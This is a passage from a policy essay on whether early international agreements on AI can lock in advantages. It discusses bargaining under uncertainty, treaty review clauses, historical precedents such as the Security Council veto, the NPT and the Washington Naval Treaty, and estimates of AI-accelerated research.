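(√80 + √20) / 2 ≈ 6.7

to each of them. A certain 45 is worth the same, since √45 is also about 6.7. Each side would therefore accept any certain share above 45, and an equal split makes both better off.

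Once they learn that A will win, A will accept no less than the 80 it would have without a deal. That leaves B with the 20 it would have anyway, so neither gains from a deal. The range of deals both would accept shrinks even before that. If both put A's chance of winning at 90%, A wants at least 72 and B at least 24. That leaves less than 4 to share, compared with 10 at even odds, and A would now refuse an equal split.

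Forethought uses a more extreme example, in which the winner between the United States and China controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser has 1. It assumes that each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls. At even odds, each side would accept any deal that gave it more than 100 units, which leaves 9,800 to share. The amount left to share falls to 6,016 when one side has a 90% chance of winning and to 879 when it has a 99% chance. An equal split remains acceptable to both until one side's chance exceeds about 92%.

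The size of the benefit depends heavily on how much governments fear losing. It is 10 out of 100 with the square root and 98% of everything in Forethought's example. A government that cared only about its average result would value the 80–20 gamble at 50, so it would gain nothing from a guaranteed half. Forethought's numbers show that a large gain is possible, but they are not an estimate of what a real treaty would be worth.

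The two sides also have to agree on the odds. If each believed it had a 90% chance of winning, as Amodei feared, each would demand more than 72 in the square-root example, and no division of 100 could satisfy both. Such overconfidence would prevent a deal, just as knowing the winner in advance would.

When the odds are close to even and both sides accept them, leverage has less influence on the terms. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, describes such deals as reflecting "mutual benefit rather than bargaining power". The paper compares them to choices behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's device for asking what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. A government that does not know whether it will be the first to build AI capable of disabling nuclear weapons has a reason to support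 a ban on using AI that way. Governments are only partly ignorant of their odds, as Forethought admits, since they already know who has more chips, and a side with better odds can still insist on better terms.

Forethought also argues that delay reduces the expected gain from a deal even if one side is already ahead. News will shift the odds in a direction neither side can predict. The gain falls more when the odds become more lopsided than it rises when they move the same distance towards even, so news makes a deal less valuable on average. The side that is ahead may still want to hold out because waiting improves its leverage, but the other side can offer it a larger share to sign now.

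The hardest part is making the winner keep its side of the deal. A reader of Forethought's summary replied that stronger parties have often broken their deals, and asked how anyone would ensure that they keep these. This is a severe form of the commitment problem, because a state that has won everything no longer fears sanctions or a bad reputation.

Forethought first suggests that both states grow at the same pace, so that each can punish small violations before the other gets too far ahead. This works only if each can see what the other is doing and no single violation is decisive. It also suggests that each state hand some decisions to AI systems that would enforce the deal even against the government that built them. The two states could also build a joint force to police the agreement, or merge some of their functions until neither could manage alone, as members of the European Union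 did with trade and currency.

Growing in step has precedents in nuclear arms control, where states used satellites and inspectors to count missiles. Automated enforcement has no track record, and a state would have to trust machinery its rival might have altered. Forethought is more hopeful than not about enforcement, but by its own account the most ambitious methods depend on technology that does not yet exist. To benefit from uncertainty, states would have to sign before they knew whether those methods worked.

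### Deciding before the facts are in

Early agreement has another problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to control early, when few businesses and habits depend on it, but that is also when people know least about its consequences. By the time its harms are clear, many people and companies rely on it, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

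An early treaty on AI could easily regulate the wrong thing. For example, if it capped the computing power used to train a model, developers might get the same ability from a smaller model by giving it more time to work on each task. The cap would then hold back harmless projects and miss dangerous ones. If the treaty was also hard to amend, this mistake would be hard to correct.

States can more easily accept a fair division of power and benefits while they don't know who will win, but technical limits are more likely to be wrong while they don't know what AI will do. Both kinds of uncertainty fade with time. This suggests that states should settle early how they will share power and benefits, and leave technical limits easy to revise. The two are hard to separate completely, because a technical limit also affects who gets ahead.

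Even a division of benefits can go wrong if the parties do not understand what they are dividing. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

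Forethought therefore proposes several safeguards. Parties might have to pass a test of their understanding of a deal before they enter it. A tribunal, or an AI model that both sides chose in advance, could void a deal if one party had seriously misjudged it given what that party could have known at the time, but not simply because the party did badly out of it. A cap could prevent anyone from committing more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Other rules could restrict how the owners used what they gained, for example by forbidding weapons.

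Forethought designed most of these safeguards for individuals, and some would work poorly between governments. No one could make the United States or China take a test. A state that had come out ahead would have good reason to claim that it had misjudged the deal, so a power to void agreements could become an excuse for breaking them. A cap is more promising because both sides can write it into the treaty without anyone having to judge how wise they are. It limits the damage from a bad deal, but it leaves most of the future for the winner to take.

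### Expiry dates and reviews

States can also agree now for a limited time. Forethought suggests a first deal that covers only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. The founders of the satellite organization Intelsat similarly began with interim agreements in 1964. A shorter term should make a deal easier to reach, since Fearon's work on bargaining suggests that states hold out longer when the terms will last.

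An expiry date favours the side that is growing stronger. In the two-period example, a deal that expires after the first period gives B the same 95 it would get from reopening the terms. If both sides know the date, they may also spend the years before it racing for a better position in the next round. Forethought acknowledges this weakness and adds that the race could make the original deal collapse before it expires.

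A review clause has a different effect, because the old terms remain in force unless the parties agree to change them. B's fallback in the second period is 45, so it could threaten to leave in order to raise its share from 40 to 45, but it would have no equally good way to get 55. A leader should therefore prefer a review to an expiry date, and a rising state should prefer the reverse. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible.

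Thirty or even 20 years looks far too long for a technical limit on AI. If models improve every few months, a fixed review date will probably come too early or too late. A review triggered by a measurable change in AI would work better, as long as the parties agree beforehand how to measure it.

### A convention with a trigger

The philosopher MacAskill (2026) proposes a procedure of this kind. Governments would define in advance the point that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, using technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guides. A panel of leading experts would decide when AI had reached it. The United States would commit beforehand to pause frontier AI development for one month at that point and hold an international convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

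The delegates would draft treaties on matters that existing law barely covers. These include limits on further AI development, new weapons, the ownership of resources in space, the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and the rights, if any, of digital minds.

MacAskill wants the trigger for negotiations to come late enough that politicians take the danger seriously and can use AI to help them think it through. He also wants it to come before AI poses a serious risk of taking control, and before one country becomes much more powerful than all the others, so that weaker countries can still resist with ordinary threats. Amodei, by contrast, wants democracies to build a larger advantage before they negotiate.

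His proposal is less equal than that timing suggests. He expects the United States would probably still make the main decisions, with other countries advising. He compares the convention to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter he describes as almost wholly American in origin. He considers a larger role for other countries but doubts that it is politically feasible. China would have to halt its own work for a month in exchange for a limited say, and it might refuse. A better offer would be to settle the voting rules and the panel's membership now, while neither side can be sure whom they will favour.

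The one-month pause is also doubtful, because the leader would have to stop just when it might be close to a decisive advantage, which is when a promise to stop is hardest to believe. MacAskill answers that pausing would make rivals less likely to steal models, cut off supplies or attack, and that political leaders may fear what an intelligence explosion would do to their own position. The first answer fits Fearon's theory, in which a rising state can gain by limiting its own strength, but that answer is convincing only if American leaders think those threats are real.

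One month is very little time to write treaties. Cold War negotiators spent years on a complete nuclear test ban without agreeing on how to inspect it. MacAskill allows for an extension, and he expects that experts and governments would do much of the drafting beforehand if they knew a convention was planned. If the United States leads China by six to seven months, as ChinaTalk estimates, it could pause for one month and stay ahead, but a year's pause would use up its lead unless China also stopped.

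The trigger could fail as well. If AI improved so quickly that the convention met after the decisive advances, its treaties would have little force. If the explosion never came, governments might have used the promise of later talks to put off rules for slowly building harms. MacAskill does not intend the convention to replace earlier agreements, and some would have to come first, because delegates could not confirm that other countries had paused unless their governments had already agreed on how to inspect one another's data centres.

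## How long have early international rules lasted?

Some early international rules have lasted decades longer than the balance of power they were based on. Others collapsed within 15 years or never took effect. The rules that lasted let the privileged states block any change and required little of most countries strong enough to break them. Superiority at the start did not guarantee an agreement. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it still could not get the agreement it proposed.

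### How an early choice becomes hard to reverse

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) found that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can lock an economy into one of them even if it is not the best.

Puffert's *Path Dependence* illustrates Arthur's model with a numerical example. Two techniques, A and B, compete for users. Before anyone has adopted either, people who prefer A get a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and people who prefer B get the reverse. Each technique's payoff then rises by 1 for everyone with every ten adoptions. At first people choose the technique they prefer, so each one's share of users depends on who happens to arrive. But once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, and everyone chooses A from then on.

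In a second version, all users have the same tastes. A starts at 10 and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at only 4 but gains 3. Each newcomer chooses A, because nobody has adopted B and it is still worth only 4. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if the same people had chosen it.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that markets usually prevent such mistakes. If B's owner can see that B will be better in the end, it can sell B below cost at first and make the money back later. Puffert replies that people often cannot tell early on which technique will turn out better. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) points out that the objection is also weaker for political institutions. Nobody can patent an institution, so an investor who paid for a better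 one could not collect the gains. If a government paid to set up a better treaty, most of the benefit would go to other countries.

Railways show how long an early choice can last. The engineer George Stephenson built his first lines with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had used that width on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. Most engineers have since preferred wider tracks, but more than half of the world's railway routes still use Stephenson's width, largely because each new line had to connect with its neighbours.

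### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn is a simple model of this process. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each red ball drawn makes red more likely next time. The share of red balls eventually settles. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the standard result that, from this starting point, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

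Suppose someone adds one extra red ball before the first draw, so that red starts with 2/3 of the balls. The first draw is red with probability 2/3, which raises the share to 3/4, and blue with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. The average result is

(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3

so the expected share stays where it was. Laulin (2020), in *A martingale approach for Pólya urn processes*, shows that this holds at every draw and for any starting mixture. The expected long-run share is therefore the same as the starting share, and the extra ball has moved it from 1/2 to 2/3.

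If the urn already holds fifty balls of each colour, one extra red ball raises the expected red share only from 1/2 to 51/101, or about 50.5%. Raising it to 2/3 would take fifty extra red balls. This arithmetic underlies the idea that a small advantage matters most at the beginning.

An early advantage only improves the odds. If the urn starts with two red balls and one blue, red ends up with the majority three times out of four. That falls to about 54% of the time if it starts with 51 red balls and 50 blue. If AI rules worked like the urn, a coalition that led at the start could still lose control of them later.

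A small change to the urn removes the early advantage. In the mathematician Bernard Friedman's version, each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Pemantle reports that the share of red then returns to 1/2 in the long run, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other.

But a head start can take a very long time to fade. Laulin's formula for the urn's expected contents implies that, in the 1,000-to-1 case, a head start would lose half its expected effect only after a number of draws about 150 digits long. If each draw instead added three balls of the colour drawn and one of the other, the effect would halve roughly every time the number of balls quadrupled. Among states, the growth of countries that dislike the rules is the main equivalent of adding balls of the other colour. Such countries nearly always exist, so how long a rule lasts depends on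 how strongly they can push against it.

### Why political rules persist

Arthur identified four conditions that make an early choice reinforce itself, and Pierson, building on the economist Douglass North, finds all four in political institutions. First, setting up an institution is expensive, so governments that have paid for one body of inspectors have little reason to pay for a second. Second, officials who have worked with a set of rules for years become better at using them. Third, following a rule is often more useful when others follow it too, as with the width of railway tracks. Fourth, a government that expects a rule to be adopted has a reason to support it early, which makes its adoption more likely.

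Pierson adds a fifth source of persistence. People with authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, so a small difference in power can grow large. For example, a party that wins an election might redraw the voting districts, which would make the next election easier to win.

Those who write the rules deliberately make them hard to change. They may fear that their opponents will soon be in charge, or they may want others to trust their promises. Pierson's examples are the European Union's unanimity requirements and the large majorities needed to amend the United States Constitution.

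Pierson writes mainly about politics inside countries, where a citizen who dislikes a law still has to obey it. A state can usually leave a treaty, and no world government forces it to stay. Pierson argues that politics lacks the competition that removes failing organizations from markets, but he treats international relations as a partial exception. Rules between states should therefore be easier to overturn than rules inside them, unless someone can block changes or leaving would seriously hurt the state that leaves.

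The following six cases differ in whether the rules survived a shift in power.

### A monopoly without an agreement

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of American wartime science, expected the American and British lead in atomic weapons to last at most three or four years. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the website Atomic Archive, they concluded that only international agreements could provide security against the arms race that would follow. Their thinking influenced a government report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely shaped. The report became the basis of an American proposal.

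The financier Bernard Baruch presented this proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, and license and inspect the rest. Once the controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs and get rid of those it had. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no great power could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect itself.

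Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that disarmament come first. A telegram by Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, quotes Gromyko's call for a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require existing stocks to be destroyed. Only the United States had such weapons, so it would have had to disarm before inspections had been shown to work.

The commission endorsed the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), reporting for the New York Herald Tribune, records Gromyko's objection that removing the veto violated the UN Charter. The plan still had to go to the Security Council, where he could veto it. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts that the talks continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the International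 Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers.

The American atomic monopoly left the United States comfortable without a deal, but it did not make the lack of a deal bad enough for the Soviet Union to accept the plan. The Soviet Union could expect to be better off without a deal once it had built a bomb. Under the plan, it would have had to stop that work and admit inspectors first, and trust the United States to disarm later, which is a form of the commitment problem.

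Different terms might also have failed. Soviet documents in *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection in the University of Maryland's Digital Archive, show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable. The ten votes in favour may also overstate the plan's support. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of these negotiations, finds that radical schemes for controlling a dangerous technology can win broad support that is fragile and partly cynical. The case is therefore weak evidence of which terms Moscow would have accepted, but it does show that a country may fail to secure rules even when it alone has a decisive weapon.

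### Privileges that outlived the balance of power

Baruch was asking the great powers to give up part of the veto they had won only a year earlier. The UN Charter of 1945 gave the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China permanent seats on the Security Council and let any one of them veto a substantive decision. In his speech, quoted at length in the cable *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, Baruch admits that the Charter allows punishment only if all five agree. H. V. Evatt, the Australian foreign minister who wrote the cable, had led the smaller countries' attempt to narrow the veto at the UN's founding conference in San Francisco.

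That attempt failed because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had the leverage. They were winning the war and made clear that there would be no organization without the veto. The smaller countries remembered the League of Nations, which the United States had never joined, and most preferred an unequal organization to another one without the strongest states.

The UN Security Council veto has lasted more than 80 years, through large shifts in power. Britain and France lost their empires, and West Germany and Japan overtook both economically. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and Russia took over its seat. The communist government in Beijing took China's seat from the government in Taiwan in 1971. UN membership has grown from 51 countries to 193.

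The veto's main protection is the UN Charter's amendment procedure. An amendment takes effect only if all five permanent members of the Security Council ratify it, so each can block any attempt to remove its veto. In the 1960s, UN members added four elected seats to the Council but left the veto unchanged. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan have campaigned together for permanent seats since the early 2000s without getting them.

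The veto has also lasted because determined states can act without the Council. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without its authorization, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Britain and France kept the veto as their power declined, but they went more than three decades after 1989 without using it, which suggests that a legal privilege can outlast the power behind it and still lose some of its practical value.

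The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains an even more explicit privilege. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France qualified, as did China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964. The treaty bars every other member from having nuclear weapons. India does not qualify as a nuclear-weapon state because it first tested a device in 1974.

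The United States and the Soviet Union largely drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together. They had leverage over other countries because they could offer allies protection and control access to nuclear technology. In return, the treaty supports the other countries' access to civilian nuclear power and commits the nuclear states to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. Countries such as Italy resisted a permanent treaty, so the drafters provided for a conference after 25 years to decide how long to extend it.

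The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It counts as nuclear states only those that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, and that cut-off has never changed. Amending the treaty requires the consent of all five nuclear states as well as a majority of the members. In 1995, members met to decide how long the treaty should continue, and they extended it indefinitely. They could have chosen another fixed period, which would have let the states without nuclear weapons ask for more disarmament each time it ran out.

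Many countries have an interest in keeping the treaty, even though it treats them unequally. A state that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbours do too, which resembles Arthur's coordination effect. Some richer countries, such as Germany and Japan, also have American protection. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear state, the only status open to it.

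Despite the cut-off, four more countries acquired nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. By 2008 India had become important enough for the countries that export nuclear technology to exempt it from some of their restrictions, but the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state stayed the same and still excluded India.

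### The naval ratio that Japan rejected

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much more of a country it put at a disadvantage. It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, and Japan to 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted limits of 175,000 tons each.

The United States had most of the leverage because it could build more ships than anyone else if there was no deal. Japan wanted 70% of the American total rather than 60%, but American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic telegrams and learned that Tokyo would accept 60% if it had to. This removed much of the uncertainty that prolongs standoffs in Fearon's model, so the Americans could hold firm.

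Japan also won an agreement from the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. This made it harder for either country to fight near Japan, where a smaller fleet could be more effective.

Any party to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty could end it at the close of 1936 or later by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the limits lasted less than 15 years. By then Japan had conquered Manchuria, and naval officers had gained influence over its government. These officers considered the treaty's ratio humiliating because it allowed Japan less battleship tonnage than Britain or the United States. As Japan grew stronger, the ratio prevented it from building a larger share of the ships it was capable of building, and the other parties had no way under the treaty to keep Japan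 in it.

Japan may have been better off staying, because the ratio also limited the United States, the stronger country. Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation in Washington, had accepted the ratio partly because he thought Japan could not win a building race against the United States. In July 1940 Congress authorized an expansion of the American navy by about 70%. A rule can therefore collapse even when keeping it would benefit the state that leaves, if that state's leaders misjudge the alternative or care greatly about status.

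### A majority without the miners

The seabed rules of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea failed for nearly the opposite reason. Developing countries had a large majority at the conference that wrote the Convention, and in 1982 they won rules that favoured them. An international authority would control mining on the deep seabed beyond national waters and run its own mining company. Private companies would have to share their technology with it, and production limits would protect countries that mined the same metals on land. After some years, three-quarters of the members could impose new rules on the rest.

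Industrial countries had the money and technology to mine the seabed, and they were free to stay out of the Convention. The United States voted against it, and Britain and West Germany also refused to sign. By 1993 enough countries had ratified the Convention to bring it into force the following year, but few of them were rich, and they would have had to pay for the new authority mostly by themselves.

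In July 1994 governments adopted an agreement that rewrote the seabed rules. It dropped the production limits and compulsory technology sharing, and let groups of states, including the main industrial ones, block decisions. It also reserved a seat on the authority's council for the country with the largest economy when the Convention took effect, if that country joined. That country was the United States, which would keep its claim to the seat even if China's economy became larger.

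The original seabed mining rules were 12 years old but had never taken effect as written. Metal prices had fallen, so seabed mining looked less urgent, and many developing countries had become friendlier to markets. But the rich countries' refusal to accept the rules also gave the rest a strong reason to reopen the text.

Other parts of the Convention did much better. The rules on navigation and on each coastal state's 200-mile economic zone gave both strong and weak countries something they wanted. The United States, the most powerful state, did not join the Convention even after the concessions of 1994, but it generally follows these rules. It still resists the seabed rules, and in April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in areas outside any country's waters.

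### Intelsat's temporary terms

The satellite organization Intelsat began in 1964 with terms that both the United States and European governments expected to change. The United States was far ahead in communications satellites and rockets. An American company, Comsat, managed the system and held about 61% of the votes. European governments disliked this, but most could not yet build an alternative.

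Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) attributes countries' willingness to join Intelsat partly to its first agreements being temporary. Negotiations over permanent terms began after five years, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped any one member's votes at 40% and moved management from Comsat to an international staff.

By then European countries had more technical experience, and the system needed their customers and ground stations. As in the earlier two-period example, the expiry date helped the side that was growing stronger. The United States still gained a working global network years before anyone else could have built one, and it kept the largest share of the votes. The new terms also required members to consult Intelsat before setting up rival international systems, which protected a network that American companies had done much to build.

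Intelsat's early rules lasted less than nine years, but the organization continued under new rules until governments privatized it in 2001. If the American terms were meant to keep the United States in control, they failed fairly quickly, though they worked much better for starting a global system.

### What separates the rules that lasted

| Rule | Who had leverage | What they got | How long it lasted | What preserved or ended it |
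|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council veto (1945) | United States, Soviet Union and Britain | A right to block decisions, shared with France and China | More than 80 years so far | Each holder can block its removal |
| Baruch Plan (1946) | United States, the only country with the bomb | No agreement | Never took effect | Moscow refused to disarm itself in advance and built its own bomb |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty cut-off (1 January 1967) | United States and Soviet Union | Legal nuclear status for five countries | Since 1970 | The five can block changes, and most others want their neighbours to comply |
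| Washington naval ratio (1922) | United States, followed by Britain | A Japanese fleet limited to 60% of theirs | Less than 15 years | Japan gave notice and left |
| Seabed rules (1982) | Developing countries in the vote, industrial ones in money and technology | Terms that favoured developing countries | 12 years on paper | Rich countries stayed out until others rewrote the rules |
| Intelsat's interim terms (1964) | United States | A majority of the votes and control of management | Less than 9 years | The members had agreed to renegotiate |

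The two privileges that lasted were both protected against amendment. This fits Pierson's account of authority well, since the founders used their power at the time to write a procedure that would protect them later. The Washington treaty had no such protection, because any party could end it by giving notice.

Blocking amendments to a rule does not make states comply with it, however. India could not change the nuclear cut-off, but it could ignore it. The veto has an advantage because it needs very little compliance. A permanent member can stop the Council from acting just by voting no. By contrast, the naval ratio required Japan to leave ships unbuilt every year, and the Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to forgo the atomic bomb.

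Whether early rules lasted also depended partly on which countries they privileged. The Soviet Union held a veto from the start, so it had a reason to defend the UN Charter against Baruch's plan. China was poor in the 1960s and on bad terms with both superpowers, but it had tested a bomb before the nuclear treaty's cut-off date, so it counted as a nuclear-weapon state when it joined in 1992. It later became far more powerful without needing to overturn either rule. Japan, by contrast, was a rising country in the 1930s, and the rules kept it below the leading powers.

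These differences suggest how rules for AI might fare, leaving aside ways AI itself could make an advantage permanent. A cap that held China's computing power at 60% of America's would resemble the naval ratio, and China would have a growing reason to leave as its own chip industry improved. A rule that let existing AI powers, including China, keep certain systems while other countries agreed not to build them would be more likely to last. But it would preserve much less of the lead over China that Amodei wants from the first rules.

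Arthur's mechanisms seem to matter most for rules that help states coordinate. Each country that joins a satellite network or adopts the same navigation rules makes them more useful to the rest. With limits on weapons, compliance can instead encourage cheating, because a state that secretly rearms gains more when its rivals have disarmed. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a neighbour's restraint makes it safer to stay without the bomb but also makes a secret bomb more valuable.

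### The trouble with six cases

Lasting rules are easier to remember than rules that disappeared, so a list of famous cases probably makes early rules look more durable than they are. In 1899, for instance, governments meeting at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. When they met again in 1907, several major powers declined to renew the ban, and aeroplanes were soon bombing cities. The ban was an early rule for a new military technology, but it seldom appears in arguments about AI.

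A fairer test would list every early rule and count how many survived. Pierson describes a similar study by the political scientist Theda Skocpol, who looked for every American voluntary association that had ever enrolled more than 1% of the population, with a lower threshold for single-sex groups. She found 58 since the 1830s, of which 26 were still above the threshold in the late 1990s. But her list still leaves out associations that never became large, just as a list of signed treaties would leave out the Baruch Plan.

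The six cases are not independent either. The same five countries hold the vetoes and the recognized nuclear arsenals, and the veto of 1945 was one of the main obstacles to the atomic plan of 1946. The two durable privileges also share several features, including a block on amendments and a place for China. To tell which of these two features did more to preserve them, one would need a rule that had the block but excluded a rising great power. India's exclusion from the recognized nuclear powers comes closest. The definition of a nuclear-weapon state survived, but India built a bomb anyway, which suggests that the block preserves a rule's text better than it secures compliance.

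## Would AI make an early advantage permanent?

AI could make an early advantage last far longer than the historical ones did, but a technical lead alone probably won't be enough. By late 2026 AI was speeding up AI research, though probably not enough for the speed-up to sustain itself. A leader that wanted a permanent advantage would have to use its lead, while it lasted, to stop others from catching up. Rules could also become permanent without a permanent leader, because two equally strong countries could create them.

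### The critical window

A critical window is a limited period in which one country or coalition has an AI capability that gives it a large security advantage. Amodei's two examples are AI that makes nuclear deterrence unreliable and AI that gives a country dominance in cyber offence.

In both examples, the window opens when the leading country crosses a threshold and closes when a rival crosses it too or finds a defence. If the rival is six months behind, the window lasts about six months at most, unless the leader can hold the rival back.

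Besides objecting that no decisive moment had come, Patel doubted that anyone could predict whom the spread would favour, since the internet had helped authoritarian governments more than people expected. He suggested that a regime like North Korea's might need only mediocre AI to stay in power. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that constant claims of imminent AGI make the current course of AI look inevitable. That is a good reason to distrust companies' forecasts, but it does not rule out a threshold in cyber offence or nuclear deterrence.

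Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but he answers Patel that countries will still reach the important thresholds at different times. This is a good reply, because a technology can reach everyone within a year and one country can still have it to itself for six months. But Amodei also said that "the other side is always catching up", which means that each lead will be temporary.

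The leader can therefore affect the long run only by using the window to put something in place that outlasts it. It could negotiate a treaty, which is what Amodei wants, or seize control, though he says that taking complete control would be wrong. The American atomic monopoly is one discouraging precedent for a treaty, since that window lasted about four years and closed without an agreement.

### How a lead grows or shrinks

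A lead can stay the same in months while the difference in capability grows. Suppose that countries A and B follow the same path of progress, with B six months behind. A's systems are then ahead by the progress A made in the last six months, so the gap in capability grows if progress speeds up.

If A stays six months ahead of B, the size of its advantage depends on how capability grows. If capability doubles every six months, it goes 1, 2, 4, 8, and A always has twice as much as B. If progress speeds up further progress, capability might go 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 over the same intervals. A then starts with twice B's capability and has five times as much after 18 months. If each advance is harder than the last, capability might go 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and A goes from having twice B's capability to 1.25 times as much after 18 months.

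Leaks change the result because they let B take shortcuts. B's companies might hire A's researchers, read their papers, steal their models or train on those models' outputs. Suppose both countries double their capability every six months, but B also closes a quarter of the remaining gap each time.

| A's capability divided by B's | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
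| Progress speeds up further progress | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Each advance is harder than the last | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Constant growth, with leaks | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Faster progress and leaks can happen together. If capability doubles every four months, a six-month lead gives A an advantage of

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

If both countries then progress twice as fast, the same six months are worth

2^(6/2) = 8

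B would have to cut its lag to three months just to bring A's advantage back to 2.8.

This affects how to interpret the open-model lag, a common measure of leaks. The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open model, one that anyone can download, that matches it. A short lag means that no country can keep an advantage from a released capability for long. But the gap in capability can grow even if the lag stays the same for several years, because each month may bring more progress than before. The lag also excludes models that a company keeps to itself.

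Leaks seem to shorten the American lead considerably. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap with China would be about twice as long if Chinese labs benefited less from following American ones, which implies that following now saves them six or seven months.

### Is AI progress feeding on itself?

The lead would widen fastest if each improvement in AI made the next one come sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would happen. Recursive self-improvement usually means AI building better AI, and in the strictest sense it means doing so without any human help. Cunningham and colleagues study a more precise condition, "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

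Their central quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of discovery when algorithms become 1% better. If the rate rises by less than 1%, progress gradually slows. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is constant, and if it rises by more, growth accelerates. These cases are the three rows without leaks in the table.

To apply this to real data, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities. Acceleration sustains itself if

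R × E × C > 1

R is the return to research, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. C is how much capability rises as algorithms improve. They estimate it at 6.5, using an index of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI. E, the effect of more capable AI on research effort, must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

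They have almost no direct evidence for E, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gives

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9% per point. This is well short of 15%, even though the fourfold figure is probably too high.

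The gain per point may have risen recently, though, which an average would not show. A gain of 5% per point over the first 12 points and 20% per point over the last four would produce the same fourfold total, and would put the latest models above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, so their result is better evidence about the past two years than about the next two.

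Bottlenecks might still stop the acceleration. If a research project has two steps that take equally long and AI makes one of them instantaneous, the project becomes only twice as fast, because the other step takes as long as before. The remaining step could be running experiments that need scarce chips, or deciding which ideas are worth trying. AI progress might then come in spurts that fade when the easy part is done.

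In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, provided a more direct measurement after studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Its main result, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, was that the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that more computing power did not explain the speed-up, and its best guess was that AI's help with research explained about 80% of it.

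If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was before. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one, and plans stronger security and monitoring by then. It said in August that its models had not reached that threshold. METR's central estimate is close to the threshold, and the upper end of the range is above it.

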